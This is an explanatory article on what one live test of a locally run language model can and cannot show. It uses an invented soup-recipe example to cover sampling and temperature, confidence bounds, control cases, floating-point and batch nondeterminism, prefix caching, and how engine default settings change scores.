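# What a Single Live Test of a Local Language Model Can Show: Repeated Runs, Wording, Subject Matter, Models and Languages

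## Live calls to a local model and what they are used for

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts while training the model on a large amount of text. Given the beginning of a text, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as files, so anyone whose computer has enough memory can run the model. A local model is one that runs on hardware the tester controls.

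People who build something on a local model usually need it to behave in a particular way, such as replying in a fixed format or refusing certain requests. The quickest check is a live call, which is one real request to the running model. If the reply is right, the tester writes "validated" in a record, and anyone who reads the record later has to work out what that word covers.

### An example: the soup recipe

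The following example is invented, including its timings. A developer is building an assistant that answers questions about short documents. She worries about questions the document does not answer, because a fluent guess is worse than no answer at all. The behaviour she wants is this: when the document lacks the answer, the reply points that out and supplies no answer from elsewhere. She picks one case, that is, one concrete situation in which to test the behaviour. Her document is a recipe:

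> This red lentil soup serves four. Fry one chopped onion in two tablespoons of oil for five minutes. Add 250 g of red lentils, a litre of vegetable stock and a teaspoon of cumin. Simmer for 25 minutes. Blend half of the soup, return it to the pot and season with salt and lemon juice.

She first gives an instruction to answer only from the text and to point out when the text has no answer, then the recipe, and then the question "How many days does the soup keep in the refrigerator?"

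The recipe doesn't mention storage, but many other texts about soup say how long it keeps, so the question is a fair test of whether the model will give an answer that isn't in the recipe. "Three to four days in a sealed container" would fail the test, even though it is decent kitchen advice.

She sends the request to a model with 8 billion weights running on an old laptop. The reply, "The recipe does not say how long the soup keeps," arrives after about forty seconds and counts as a pass. She writes in the project's record, "Questions the document does not answer: validated on a live model."

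### From the request to the verdict

The program that runs the model on her laptop is an inference engine, which Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) define in *The Silent Hyperparameter* as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model and generate completions (the transformer is the network design behind most current language models). They counted 200 engines in January 2026, including 121 that users can host themselves. Well-known engines include llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama. The same weights can give different answers on different engines.

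The developer uses Ollama. Ollama's *Generate a chat message* describes a request sent to an address on the user's own machine. The request contains a model name, a list of messages and optional settings. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and text.

A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a list of messages has to be turned into one sequence first. The chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, does this and puts control tokens around each message to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One template encloses each user message between opening and closing instruction markers, while the other starts every turn with a marker for the speaker's role. According to the guide, either model would perform drastically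 worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

The engine now generates a reply from the token sequence. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* divides this process into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the engine converts the tokens into numerical representations and runs the whole request through the network at once. During decode, it produces the reply one token at a time. For each new token, it uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, and checks whether to stop. If it continues, it repeats these steps with the selected token added to the sequence.

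Chance comes in when the engine selects the next token. Suppose the reply so far is "The recipe does not", and the only possible next tokens are "say" with probability 0.6, "mention" with 0.3 and "specify" with 0.1 (the figures are invented, and a real vocabulary is vastly larger). Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of course notes on text generation, describes two basic ways to choose. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "mention" comes up in about three draws out of ten. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "say", but may not produce the most probable reply as a whole. Hardly anyone searches for that reply, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length.

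Temperature adjusts how often sampling departs from the favourite. The engine raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T), with the sum running over all tokens v.

At T = 1, the three probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.7, the developer's setting, they become roughly 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. At T = 2, they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so testers usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0, as Pape and colleagues do.

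Engines offer other controls on the same step, such as top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 applied to the original three figures would exclude "specify".

The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The developer set hers to 42. Ollama lists the seed as an option for making outputs reproducible, because the same seed should lead to the same draws.

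The loop ends when the model produces a special end token, when the text matches a stop sequence the tester specified, or when the reply reaches its maximum length. Ollama then returns the text with the reason for stopping, the token counts and the time each phase took. The sample reply in its documentation has 11 tokens in the request and 18 in the answer. The call took 175 milliseconds in total, including 101 to load the model and 52 to generate the answer, or about 3 milliseconds per generated token. The documentation doesn't name the hardware, so these figures can't be used to estimate speed on a laptop. Loading took more than half the time in this example, and a first call can be the slowest because the engine has to load the weights before it can do anything else. It can then keep them in memory for the next request.

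The model returns only text, so a scorer is needed to turn the reply into a pass or a failure. The scorer can be a rule, a program, a person or a second model. UK AISI's *Scorers*, part of the documentation for the testing toolkit of the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual forms. A scorer may extract a specific answer from the reply, measure how closely the reply resembles a target text, use another model to judge whether the reply fits a description of the ideal answer, or apply some other rubric, such as whether a file is valid.

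In the soup example, the developer scores the reply herself. To pass, the reply must point out that the recipe gives no storage time, and it must not offer one. A reply like "The recipe does not say, but lentil soup usually keeps for three to four days" fails, even though many users would be happy with it. She needs to have decided this before she reads any replies.

### Live calls and stored replies

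Much of the testing of software built around language models doesn't call a model. LangChain's *Unit testing*, a guide for a widely used toolkit, recommends replacing the real model with a fake that returns scripted replies, which makes the tests fast, free and repeatable. Pydantic's *Testing* gives the same advice for a rival toolkit and describes a setting that blocks accidental requests to a real model.

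In Pydantic's worked example, the program under test fetches weather forecasts, and the test requests the weather in London on 28 November 2024. Whatever the request, the stand-in model looks up the weather for a place called "a" on 1 January 2024, because those values are hard-coded. The test passes when "Sunny with a chance of rain" appears in the database. This is a good test of the program, because it checks that the request goes out, the lookup runs and the result is stored. It doesn't test how a language model would handle a question about London.

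Recordings fall between the two. LangChain's *Integration testing* describes a tool that saves the traffic of the first call in a file known as a cassette and plays it back on every later run, so only the first run is live. If the soup developer recorded her call and replayed it every night for three months, she would collect about ninety passes, all from the same forty seconds of computation. Once she edits her instruction, the cassette is no longer a usable test, because the saved reply belongs to the old request. LangChain advises deleting it and recording again.

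LangChain's guide reserves live calls for questions that can't be answered with a fake model, such as whether the components work together and whether the response time is acceptable. Because replies vary from run to run, the guide suggests checking their structure rather than their exact wording, such as whether there is a message of the right type or whether the model called the right tool. These checks are sensible for finding broken connections, but they would not help with the soup example, where "Three to four days" has the same structure as the correct reply. To test a behaviour, someone or something has to judge the content of the reply.

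### Why testers stop at one

To limit spending on paid services, LangChain advises its users to cap the length of replies, choose smaller models and run live tests only at certain points, such as before a release. Live tests of a local model take up time instead, and the wait is long on slow hardware. Hugging Face explains that the time to the first token depends mainly on the prefill phase, so a long document delays the start of the reply. Each token after that adds to the wait.

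According to Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, three runs take roughly three times as many model calls as one, before any variation in prompt or seed. That work is about agents that write software, but the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose the soup developer wanted ten repeats for each combination of five wordings, five subject areas, three models and three languages. She would need 2,250 calls, which would take her laptop 25 hours at forty seconds each.

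Habit is probably as much a reason as cost for running a live test only once. In ordinary software, a function that returns the right result for an input will usually do so again, and a test that has passed keeps passing until someone changes the code. Programmers rely on this. Pydantic tells users that unit tests for its toolkit are just like unit tests for any other Python code, which is true when a stand-in replaces the real model. A live test looks the same on the screen, but LangChain's guide points out that the model's replies are nondeterministic and so need different testing strategies from traditional software.

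### What one call holds fixed

Jarmak observes that teams often freeze one prompt and call the resulting configuration fixed, although many other wordings would mean the same. Wording is the easiest choice to overlook because the tester wrote it and it looks like part of the task. A single call, like the soup developer's, also covers only one run, one subject, one model and one language.

| Condition | In the soup call | What a change would look like |
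|---|---|---|
| Run | One run, seed 42 | The identical request with seed 43, or sent again the next morning |
| Wording | "How many days does the soup keep in the refrigerator?" | "What is the fridge life of this soup?", or the same question placed above the recipe |
| Domain | Cooking | A cough syrup leaflet, with a question about driving that the leaflet does not answer |
| Model | One model with 8 billion weights | A model from another developer, or a copy of the same one with its weights stored in fewer bits |
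| Language | English | Instruction, recipe and question all in Polish |

A repeat is the identical request sent again. A wording variant is a request for the same thing in different words or a different layout, and the correct verdict on the reply stays the same because the recipe still contains nothing about storage. A domain is a subject area, such as cooking, medicine or law, and testing another one requires a new document and a new question. A second recipe with another unanswerable question would be a new case in the same domain, which is a smaller change. The developer has not yet tried a new case or a new domain.

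The engine, the temperature and the scorer also stayed the same during the developer's call. They are part of the setup, which a tester records and keeps fixed while varying one of the five conditions. Some changes, however, also alter part of the setup or require the tester to alter it. A different model usually comes with its own chat template, so the token sequence changes even if the developer's request stays the same. A scorer that searches replies for the words "does not say" will fail every correct answer in Polish.

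## What one pass or one failure proves

The soup developer wrote "validated" after one passing reply. A reader could take this to mean that the model can, usually does, or always does point out a missing answer, or only that her program reached a running model and got a reply. One call settles some of these claims but gives little evidence about others.

| Claim | In the soup example | After one pass | After one failure |
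|---|---|---|---|
| It can happen | The model is able to point out that the recipe gives no storage time | Proved | Still open |
| It usually happens | The model does so in most calls | A little more likely | Less likely, but still open |
| It always happens | The model does so in every call | Still open | Refuted |
| The software path works | The request reaches the model and a reply reaches the scorer | Proved for this request | Proved too, if the failure was a wrong answer |

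### Can, always and usually

One example proves that something can happen, and one counterexample refutes the claim that it always happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns and swans. Failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't disprove "unicorns exist", because there might be one somewhere else. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one disproves it.

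The developer's passing reply therefore proves that the model can point out a missing answer, even if the next hundred replies are wrong. If the reply had been "Three to four days", she would know that the model doesn't always do this, but she couldn't conclude that it is incapable of it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply the same reasoning to tests for dangerous capabilities. They argue that a completed task shows that a model has the capability, while a failed attempt is not strong evidence that it lacks it. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software memory errors of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model different supporting software, it exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

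One pass proves that a model can do a task, but only in a weak sense of "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Kenny denies that this player has the ability to hit the bull. Another philosopher, Mele, distinguishes two senses of being able to do something. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it. The stronger sense, which one pass doesn't prove, requires some control over the result.

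Most people who read "validated" will expect the stronger one. Jaster's definition of ability, which the same encyclopedia article describes, requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, similarly counts a task as feasible for a model only if its probability of success is above zero by a chosen margin, which excludes "lucky guesses". Both definitions make "can" a claim about how often an attempt succeeds, and one call gives little evidence of that.

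*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a worked example of what a single attempt can hide. A model tries ten tasks four times each, solving nine on every attempt and the tenth on none. The paper's "ceiling" is the share of tasks solved at least once, and its "floor" is the share solved every time. Here both are 90%. If the model gets worse and solves only six tasks, but still solves them every time, both fall to 60%. If it still solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, the ceiling stays at 90% and the floor drops to zero. A tester who tried each task once and saw six passes couldn't tell which decline had happened.

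A single failure can also mislead. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent, and on one task, one configuration scored 0.300 higher than the other in the first run. When each was run three times, both scored 0.800 every time. The original gap came from one unusually low score.

One failure disproves the claim that a model always answers correctly, but that may be the wrong standard. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) points out that engineers expect machine-learning models to make occasional mistakes, so a single mistake doesn't make a model "buggy", and recommends measuring a failure rate instead. The soup developer has to decide how often her users can put up with a wrong answer, and she can't tell from one failure whether the model is wrong more often than that.

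She also has to be sure that the model caused the failure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Duhem-Quine thesis holds that scientists often can't test a theory in isolation, because each prediction also depends on things like accurate instruments and no human error. In a live call, the scorer may have misread the reply, the chat template may have been wrong, or the engine may have cut the reply short.

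Popper accepted explanations of this kind if they led to new predictions that could turn out false. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and their calculations of its position led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The developer can test her explanation too, as long as it is more specific than "a glitch". If she suspects that the reply reached its maximum length, she can look up why it stopped, raise the limit and send the request again. If the complete reply still contains a storage time, the length limit wasn't the problem.

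### The software path

A wrong answer, like a right one, can prove that the software path works. If the model had replied "Three to four days", the developer would still have known that Ollama found the model, that the engine loaded the weights and produced text, and that the text reached her. An error message or an empty reply would have been a reason to look for a fault in the path. One success is better evidence about the path than about the model's behaviour, because the path is ordinary code.

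But confirming that the path works doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Jarmak reports tests with coding agents in which one model submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved the task in only 44%.

The proof also covers only the parts of the path that the reply depended on. Suppose a bug removed the recipe, the most important part of the developer's request, so the model received only her instruction and question. It might still reply that the recipe does not say how long the soup keeps, and she would record a pass.

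### The arithmetic of one call

The pass rate, p, is the share of calls that would pass if the tester kept sampling forever under the same conditions. After one pass, p could be almost anything above zero. A lower bound is the smallest value of p still compatible with the result at a chosen confidence level, here 95% one-sided.

The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, looks for the pass rate at which a result at least this good would occur exactly 5% of the time. For S passes in N calls, it solves

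Σ C(N,k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k) = 0.05, with the sum running from k = S to N.

With one pass in one call, only one term is left and the equation becomes p = 0.05. The lower bound is therefore 5%. A model that fails nineteen calls out of twenty would still produce the developer's result once in twenty tries, and her test can't rule that model out. (A two-sided 95% interval divides the 5% between its two ends, so its lower end is 2.5%.)

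A Bayesian calculation starts with a distribution of possible pass rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test result. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, one pass multiplies the weight of each rate by the rate itself. This gives the Beta(2,1) distribution, which has density 2p at pass rate p and a mean of 2/3. The probability that the pass rate is below x is x², so the 5th percentile is the square root of 0.05, or about 22%.

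By the same formula, one pass raises the probability that the model's pass rate is above 50% from 50% to 75%. For a rate above 90%, the probability rises from 10% to 19%, and for a rate above 99%, from 1% to about 2%. If the developer needs a model that is right 99 times out of 100, there is still only about a 2% chance that she has one.

These figures depend on the prior. Someone who has used the model for months has good reason not to treat 3% and 93% as equally likely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on statistics for small tests of language models, acknowledges that such knowledge can narrow the error bars, but it uses the uniform prior because choosing any particular alternative can be arbitrary and introduce bias. If the developer does start from experience, very little of her confidence after one call will come from the call itself.

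Another way to weigh a result is to compare its probability under two hypotheses. If a model's pass rate is either 99% or 50%, a pass on a single call has probability 0.99 under the first hypothesis and 0.50 under the second, so it favours the 99% rate by only about two to one (1.98). A failure has probability 0.01 under the first and 0.50 under the second, so it favours the 50% rate by fifty to one, which is a serious warning for anyone who needs 99%.

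One failure is much less of a warning for someone who only needs the model to be right most of the time. After it, the exact upper bound on the pass rate is 95%. With the uniform prior, the mean pass rate falls to 1/3, but there is still a 25% chance that the model passes more than half of all calls.

A failure isn't always stronger evidence than a pass, however. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the two results for a 520-prompt safety test used to judge whether a model's rate of harmful replies is at a given level or half that level. If the higher level is 0.1%, one harmful reply provides 1.7 times as much evidence as none. If it is 1%, getting no harmful replies provides 1.4 times as much evidence as getting one, because a model with the higher rate would have produced about five. A lack of failures is informative when there were enough calls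 to make failures likely, and one call to a fairly reliable model is far too few.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Many reports on language models calculate error bars with a normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The standard error of an observed pass rate r over N calls is

SE = √(r(1 − r)/N),

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of r. For one pass in one call, r is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. One failure gives an interval from 0% to 0%. In both cases the formula expresses complete certainty after a single observation.

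Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in real results. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some models' error bars had zero width and others extended beyond the 0 to 100% range. They also ran simulations with known pass rates, using tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an approximation that doesn't shrink to zero width when every answer is right.

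| Method | One-sided 95% lower bound after one pass |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% |
| Wilson | 27% |
| Uniform prior | 22% |
| Exact | 5% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious, and they are right on average over many possible pass rates. But they did not simulate anything as small as a single call, where the exact bound has an advantage. If the true pass rate is 20%, one call in five will pass, and after each of those passes the Wilson and uniform-prior bounds will both be above 20%. The exact bound exceeds the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is safer for a record that other people will rely on.

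### A pass for the wrong reason

All of these calculations depend on the scorer's verdict being correct, and a scorer can be wrong. Suppose the developer stops reading the replies herself and uses a program that searches them for "does not say". The program will pass some replies that she would fail, because they contain those words but then offer a storage time anyway.

Even a small error rate in the scorer matters when the test is a single call. If a scorer accepts every good reply but also accepts 10% of the bad ones (an invented figure), a model that never shows the behaviour will still pass one call in ten. That is above the 5% bound, so one pass no longer rules out even a true rate of zero. Kaur expresses the same limit as a ratio. If a testing procedure has a false-positive probability ε, a finding that the tester can reproduce favours "the model can do this" by 1/ε, which is ten to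 one when ε is 10%. With only one reply to judge, the developer can quickly reduce this risk by reading it carefully.

A careful reading won't help if the reply is correct for the wrong reason. A model that answers every question about every document with "The document does not say" would pass the soup test, and no scorer could fault the reply, because the recipe doesn't give a storage time. The model would pass a thousand repeated calls and still be useless to the developer's users.

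The developer can expose this model with a control case, a second case in which the same habit leads to a wrong answer. She can add one sentence to the recipe, "The soup keeps for two days in the refrigerator", and change nothing else. The correct reply is now "Two days". She chooses two days because a model that ignores the recipe and relies on general kitchen advice would be more likely to say three or four.

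| What happens (invented examples) | Original recipe | Recipe with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the recipe | "The recipe does not say": pass | "Two days": pass |
| The model always denies that there is an answer | "The recipe does not say": pass | "The recipe does not say": fail |
| The model answers from general knowledge | "Three to four days": fail | "Three to four days": fail |
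| A bug removes the recipe from the request | "The recipe does not say": pass | "The recipe does not say": fail |

The original case can't distinguish the first row from the second or the fourth. Kaur gives the general rule that a result carries no evidence if it is equally probable under both hypotheses, however impressive it looks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model which uses the recipe passes each case 95% of the time, while a model that always denies an answer passes the original case every time and the control 1% of the time. A pass on the original case then very slightly favours the model that always denies an answer, with a ratio of 0.95 to 1, while a pass on the control favours the model that uses the recipe by 95 to 1.

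The control is also a single call, so the bounds on its pass rate are just as wide. If it passes, the developer knows that the model doesn't deny every answer and that the recipe reaches the model, but not how often either case would pass. If it fails, she can't be sure that the model denies every answer, but she has lost her reason for trusting the first pass.

Scorers need controls too. Jarmak describes two graders that pass everything. They agree 100% of the time, but this doesn't show that either can recognise a bad reply. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement beyond chance, is undefined here because two graders that always give the same verdict would also agree 100% of the time by chance. A quick test is to give the scorer a reply known to be bad, such as "Three to four days", and check whether the scorer fails it.

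### When one call is enough

One call is enough to check a connection. If the developer has just installed Ollama and wants to know whether her program can reach the model, one reply from the model shows that it can.

One call can also show that a failure exists. If a colleague claims that the model never invents a storage time, a single reply of "Three to four days" disproves the claim, provided that the request and the scoring were sound. If a user reports a wrong answer and the developer gets the same answer by sending the same request once, she has reproduced the fault and can start looking for its cause.

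If the fault doesn't appear, she has learned much less. A fault that affects one call in five doesn't appear in 80% of single calls. If the fault was intermittent, one pass after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because she would probably have seen a pass without it. If the request failed every time before the repair, one pass shows that something has changed.

A broader defence of single calls is that one run often gives the same verdict as several. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts and five runs for each combination. On average, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems.

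If each call costs the same and new problems cost nothing, they show that one run per problem gives the most precise overall score. The variance of the score over N problems with R runs each is

Var = (σ² + w/R)/N,

where σ² measures how much the pass rate differs between problems and w measures the variation between runs of the same problem. With a fixed budget of B = N × R calls, this equals (Rσ² + w)/B, which is smallest when R is 1. A developer who can afford ten calls and wants to know how her model handles documents in general should therefore send ten documents once each rather than the soup recipe ten times.

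This is a good argument for making many single calls on different cases, but it doesn't justify relying on a record of one call about one recipe. Zhou and colleagues also tested only programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3, and they note that one run per problem can't show how much results vary between runs. About a fifth of their problems had mixed results over the five runs, and a tester who ran each problem once couldn't have told which ones.

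## Fixing and recording the local setup

The soup developer could send the same request tomorrow and get a different reply. The reason may be deliberate randomness, tiny differences in the arithmetic, or a setting that the engine filled in for her. She needs to know which of these apply to her laptop before she can say which parts of the first call a second one repeats.

### Random draws

Her temperature of 0.7 is the most obvious reason. With the invented probabilities for "say", "mention" and "specify" at that temperature, two calls with unrelated seeds choose the same token with probability 0.69² + 0.26² + 0.05², or about 55%, so they choose different tokens here about 45% of the time.

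Reusing the seed guarantees the same tokens only if the probabilities also stay the same. Suppose the engine picks "say" for any random number below 0.6900, and the generator produces 0.6899. If a slight change in the arithmetic moves the boundary to 0.6898, the same seed leads to "mention" instead.

A temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) removes random sampling, so the seed has no effect on the reply. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of model rankings, set a seed at temperature 0 anyway, so that anyone who later raises the temperature starts from a seeded run. But if the developer's users will get replies at a temperature of 0.7, a test at 0 examines a setup that none of them will use.

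### Sums that depend on their order

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can only store numbers in steps of 1/128, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Smaller numbers have finer steps.

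| Order | First addition | Second addition | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 1 + 0.0043 = 1.0043, nearer to 1.0078 than to 1 | 1.0078 |
| Large number second | 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1 | 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which also rounds to 1 | 1 |

In the second order, both small numbers disappear because each is too small to move the total to the next step. A language model adds long lists of numbers like these in every layer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an American AI company, includes an example in which eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produce 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

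### Batch size

Something still has to change the order of the additions between two calls. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical down to the last binary digit. The company disputes the popular explanation that the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, and quotes a passage that appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of it.

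According to Thinking Machines, the main cause is batch size, the number of requests that the engine processes together. With a large batch, each part of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some parts idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and combine the results. This can change the rounding even though the numbers being added are the same.

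The company asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant parts of the engine with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This result is the best evidence for the company's explanation, because the variation disappeared while the GPU was still computing in parallel.

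A different batch size doesn't always change the reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt sent to a model with 8 billion weights, first alone and then in larger batches. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the reply first differed from the original at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the original exactly. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

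### Text the engine remembers

Many engines use prefix caching, which means they keep their calculations for text they have already processed. If the developer asks a second question about the same recipe, the engine can reuse its work on the instruction and the recipe and process only the new question. This saves time on a slow laptop, but it also divides the calculation differently than processing the whole prompt at once.

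Thinking Machines illustrates this with an engine that adds numbers in blocks of 32. If it processes 128 tokens at once, it needs four full blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in memory and the engine handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second, and adding five partial sums rounds differently from adding four.

Pape and colleagues found that vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama all use prefix caching by default. When they turned it off in Ollama, one model answered seven more of 198 science questions correctly, a gain of 3.54 percentage points. When they turned it off in llama.cpp, the same model answered one fewer correctly.

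A call can therefore depend on what the tester sent before it. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, began with a quick check of greedy decoding on one task. When the researchers reloaded the model and repeated the task, they got the same output at every step. In the full experiment, only 100 of the 180 pairs of outputs they compared were identical. But when they reran one condition, all 80 tasks produced exactly the same output as before, even with a different driver. They suspect that the output depends on where in a run the model receives a prompt. Caching is one possible cause.

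*Vosti* (2026), a paper on repeatable inference, lists other engine features that can change the rounding, such as splitting a long prompt into chunks or guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. The paper argues that testers have to control the whole engine, because even perfectly consistent arithmetic can't make results repeatable if the engine divides the work differently between runs.

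### Ties and near-ties

Most of these differences are far too small to matter unless two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs of the same question that diverge at such a point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Rounding can also produce an exact tie between tokens, so the engine needs a rule for choosing one. PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks, takes the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. Pape and colleagues found that in LMDeploy, another engine, the choice was arbitrary because it depended on the timing of parallel parts of the chip. When they changed LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule, one model's score on the science questions fell by 3.54 points, but other scores barely changed.

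Once a token changes, everything after it can change, because the model calculates the probabilities for each new token from all the tokens before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this on a model with 8 billion weights. They sent 350 requests one at a time, then sent them again under load, so that the engine grouped them into batches. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most differed again almost immediately.

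In the soup example, suppose the two most probable first tokens are "The" with 0.412 and "Three" with 0.409 (invented figures). Greedy decoding chooses "The" and continues with "recipe does not say how long the soup keeps". If rounding shifts 0.002 from the first token to the second, it chooses "Three" and may well continue with "to four days". The developer would see a pass become a failure, although she had changed nothing and the probabilities had hardly moved. A flip between "say" and "mention" would change the text but not the verdict, so the number of different replies overstates the number of different verdicts.

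A flip is more likely in a long reply. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, more than 90% of its replies to a set of maths problems differed at some point from one combination to another. With 32-bit arithmetic, which takes about twice the memory and time, only 2.2% did.

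### One user or many

| Cause | One tester sending one request at a time | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Remains above temperature 0 | Remains above temperature 0 |
| Rounding | Remains, but the same calculation normally rounds the same way | The same |
| Batch size | Stays at one | Changes with other people's traffic |
| Cached text | Depends on the tester's earlier requests | Can also depend on other people's requests |
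| Ties | Depend on the engine's rule | Depend on the engine's rule |

A local tester is therefore in a much better position than the customer of an online service. The developer loses part of this advantage if her test script sends several requests at once, or if another program on her laptop uses the same engine in the background.

Making answers repeatable slows a server down. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer and the engine switched to its deterministic mode, the whole batch slowed to about 415 tokens per second. Someone testing alone can usually get repeatable answers by sending requests one after another, and the only drawback is a longer wait.

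### Exact repeats, different engines

With greedy decoding and one request at a time, many engines produce identical output on every run. Pape and colleagues tested whether different engines also produce the same output as each other, comparing five (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion weights on four sets of questions, covering maths, science, facts and programming.

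The researchers kept everything else the same as far as possible. All runs used temperature 0, a batch size of one, 16-bit weights and one type of GPU. The researchers applied each model's chat template themselves so that the engines couldn't format the messages differently. They ran every combination with twelve seeds.

The widest gap appeared with DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model:

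| Engine | School maths (1,319 questions) | Graduate-level science (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47% | 33.33% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 33.84% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 31.82% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 31.31% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 35.86% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 27.27% |

On the maths questions, the best and worst scores are 16.6 points apart, yet the standard deviation over the twelve seeds was 0.00 for every figure in the table. A tester who had only Ollama could have run the maths test twelve times, seen 61.87% each time and concluded that the score was a very reliable measure of the model. If she treated the runs as 15,828 independent answers, the usual formula would give her a 95% interval from about 61.1% to 62.6%, and the other five results all lie far outside it.

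Twelve identical runs show that the setup is stable, but they are in effect one run repeated, and they don't show what another engine would do with the same weights. For example, if the developer switches to temperature 0 and gets the same correct sentence fifty times from Ollama, she has learned nothing about llama.cpp from the last 49 runs.

The overall scores also understate the disagreement. Ollama and the reference gave different answers to 27.37% of the maths questions, far more than the gap between their scores, because some differences cancelled out or involved two wrong answers.

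The table shows the worst case, and most gaps were smaller. For Qwen3 4B, the engines' maths scores were within 0.38 points of each other. The reference's ranking of the five models held in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the choice of engine rarely changed which model scored higher. Scores could also vary between runs on the same engine. One large reasoning model's science scores on vLLM had a standard deviation of 2.56 points. The differences between engines were about as large at a temperature of 0.7 as with greedy decoding, and the widest gap on a second type of GPU was 17.2 points.

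### Settings the engine fills in

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to default settings rather than to rounding. Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes recently used tokens less likely to appear again. The penalty can stop a model from repeating itself endlessly, but a worked solution to a maths problem has to repeat the same numbers and symbols, which is probably why the penalty did so much harm here. Turning it off by setting it to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's maths score from 61.87% to 73.54%.

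Ollama also put a special start token in front of the text. The researchers' template had already supplied the one the model needed, so the model received two. Removing the extra token raised the same score from 61.87% to 69.22%, with the penalty unchanged. LMDeploy also added a second start token for this model, and removing it raised the score there from 73.54% to 78.24%.

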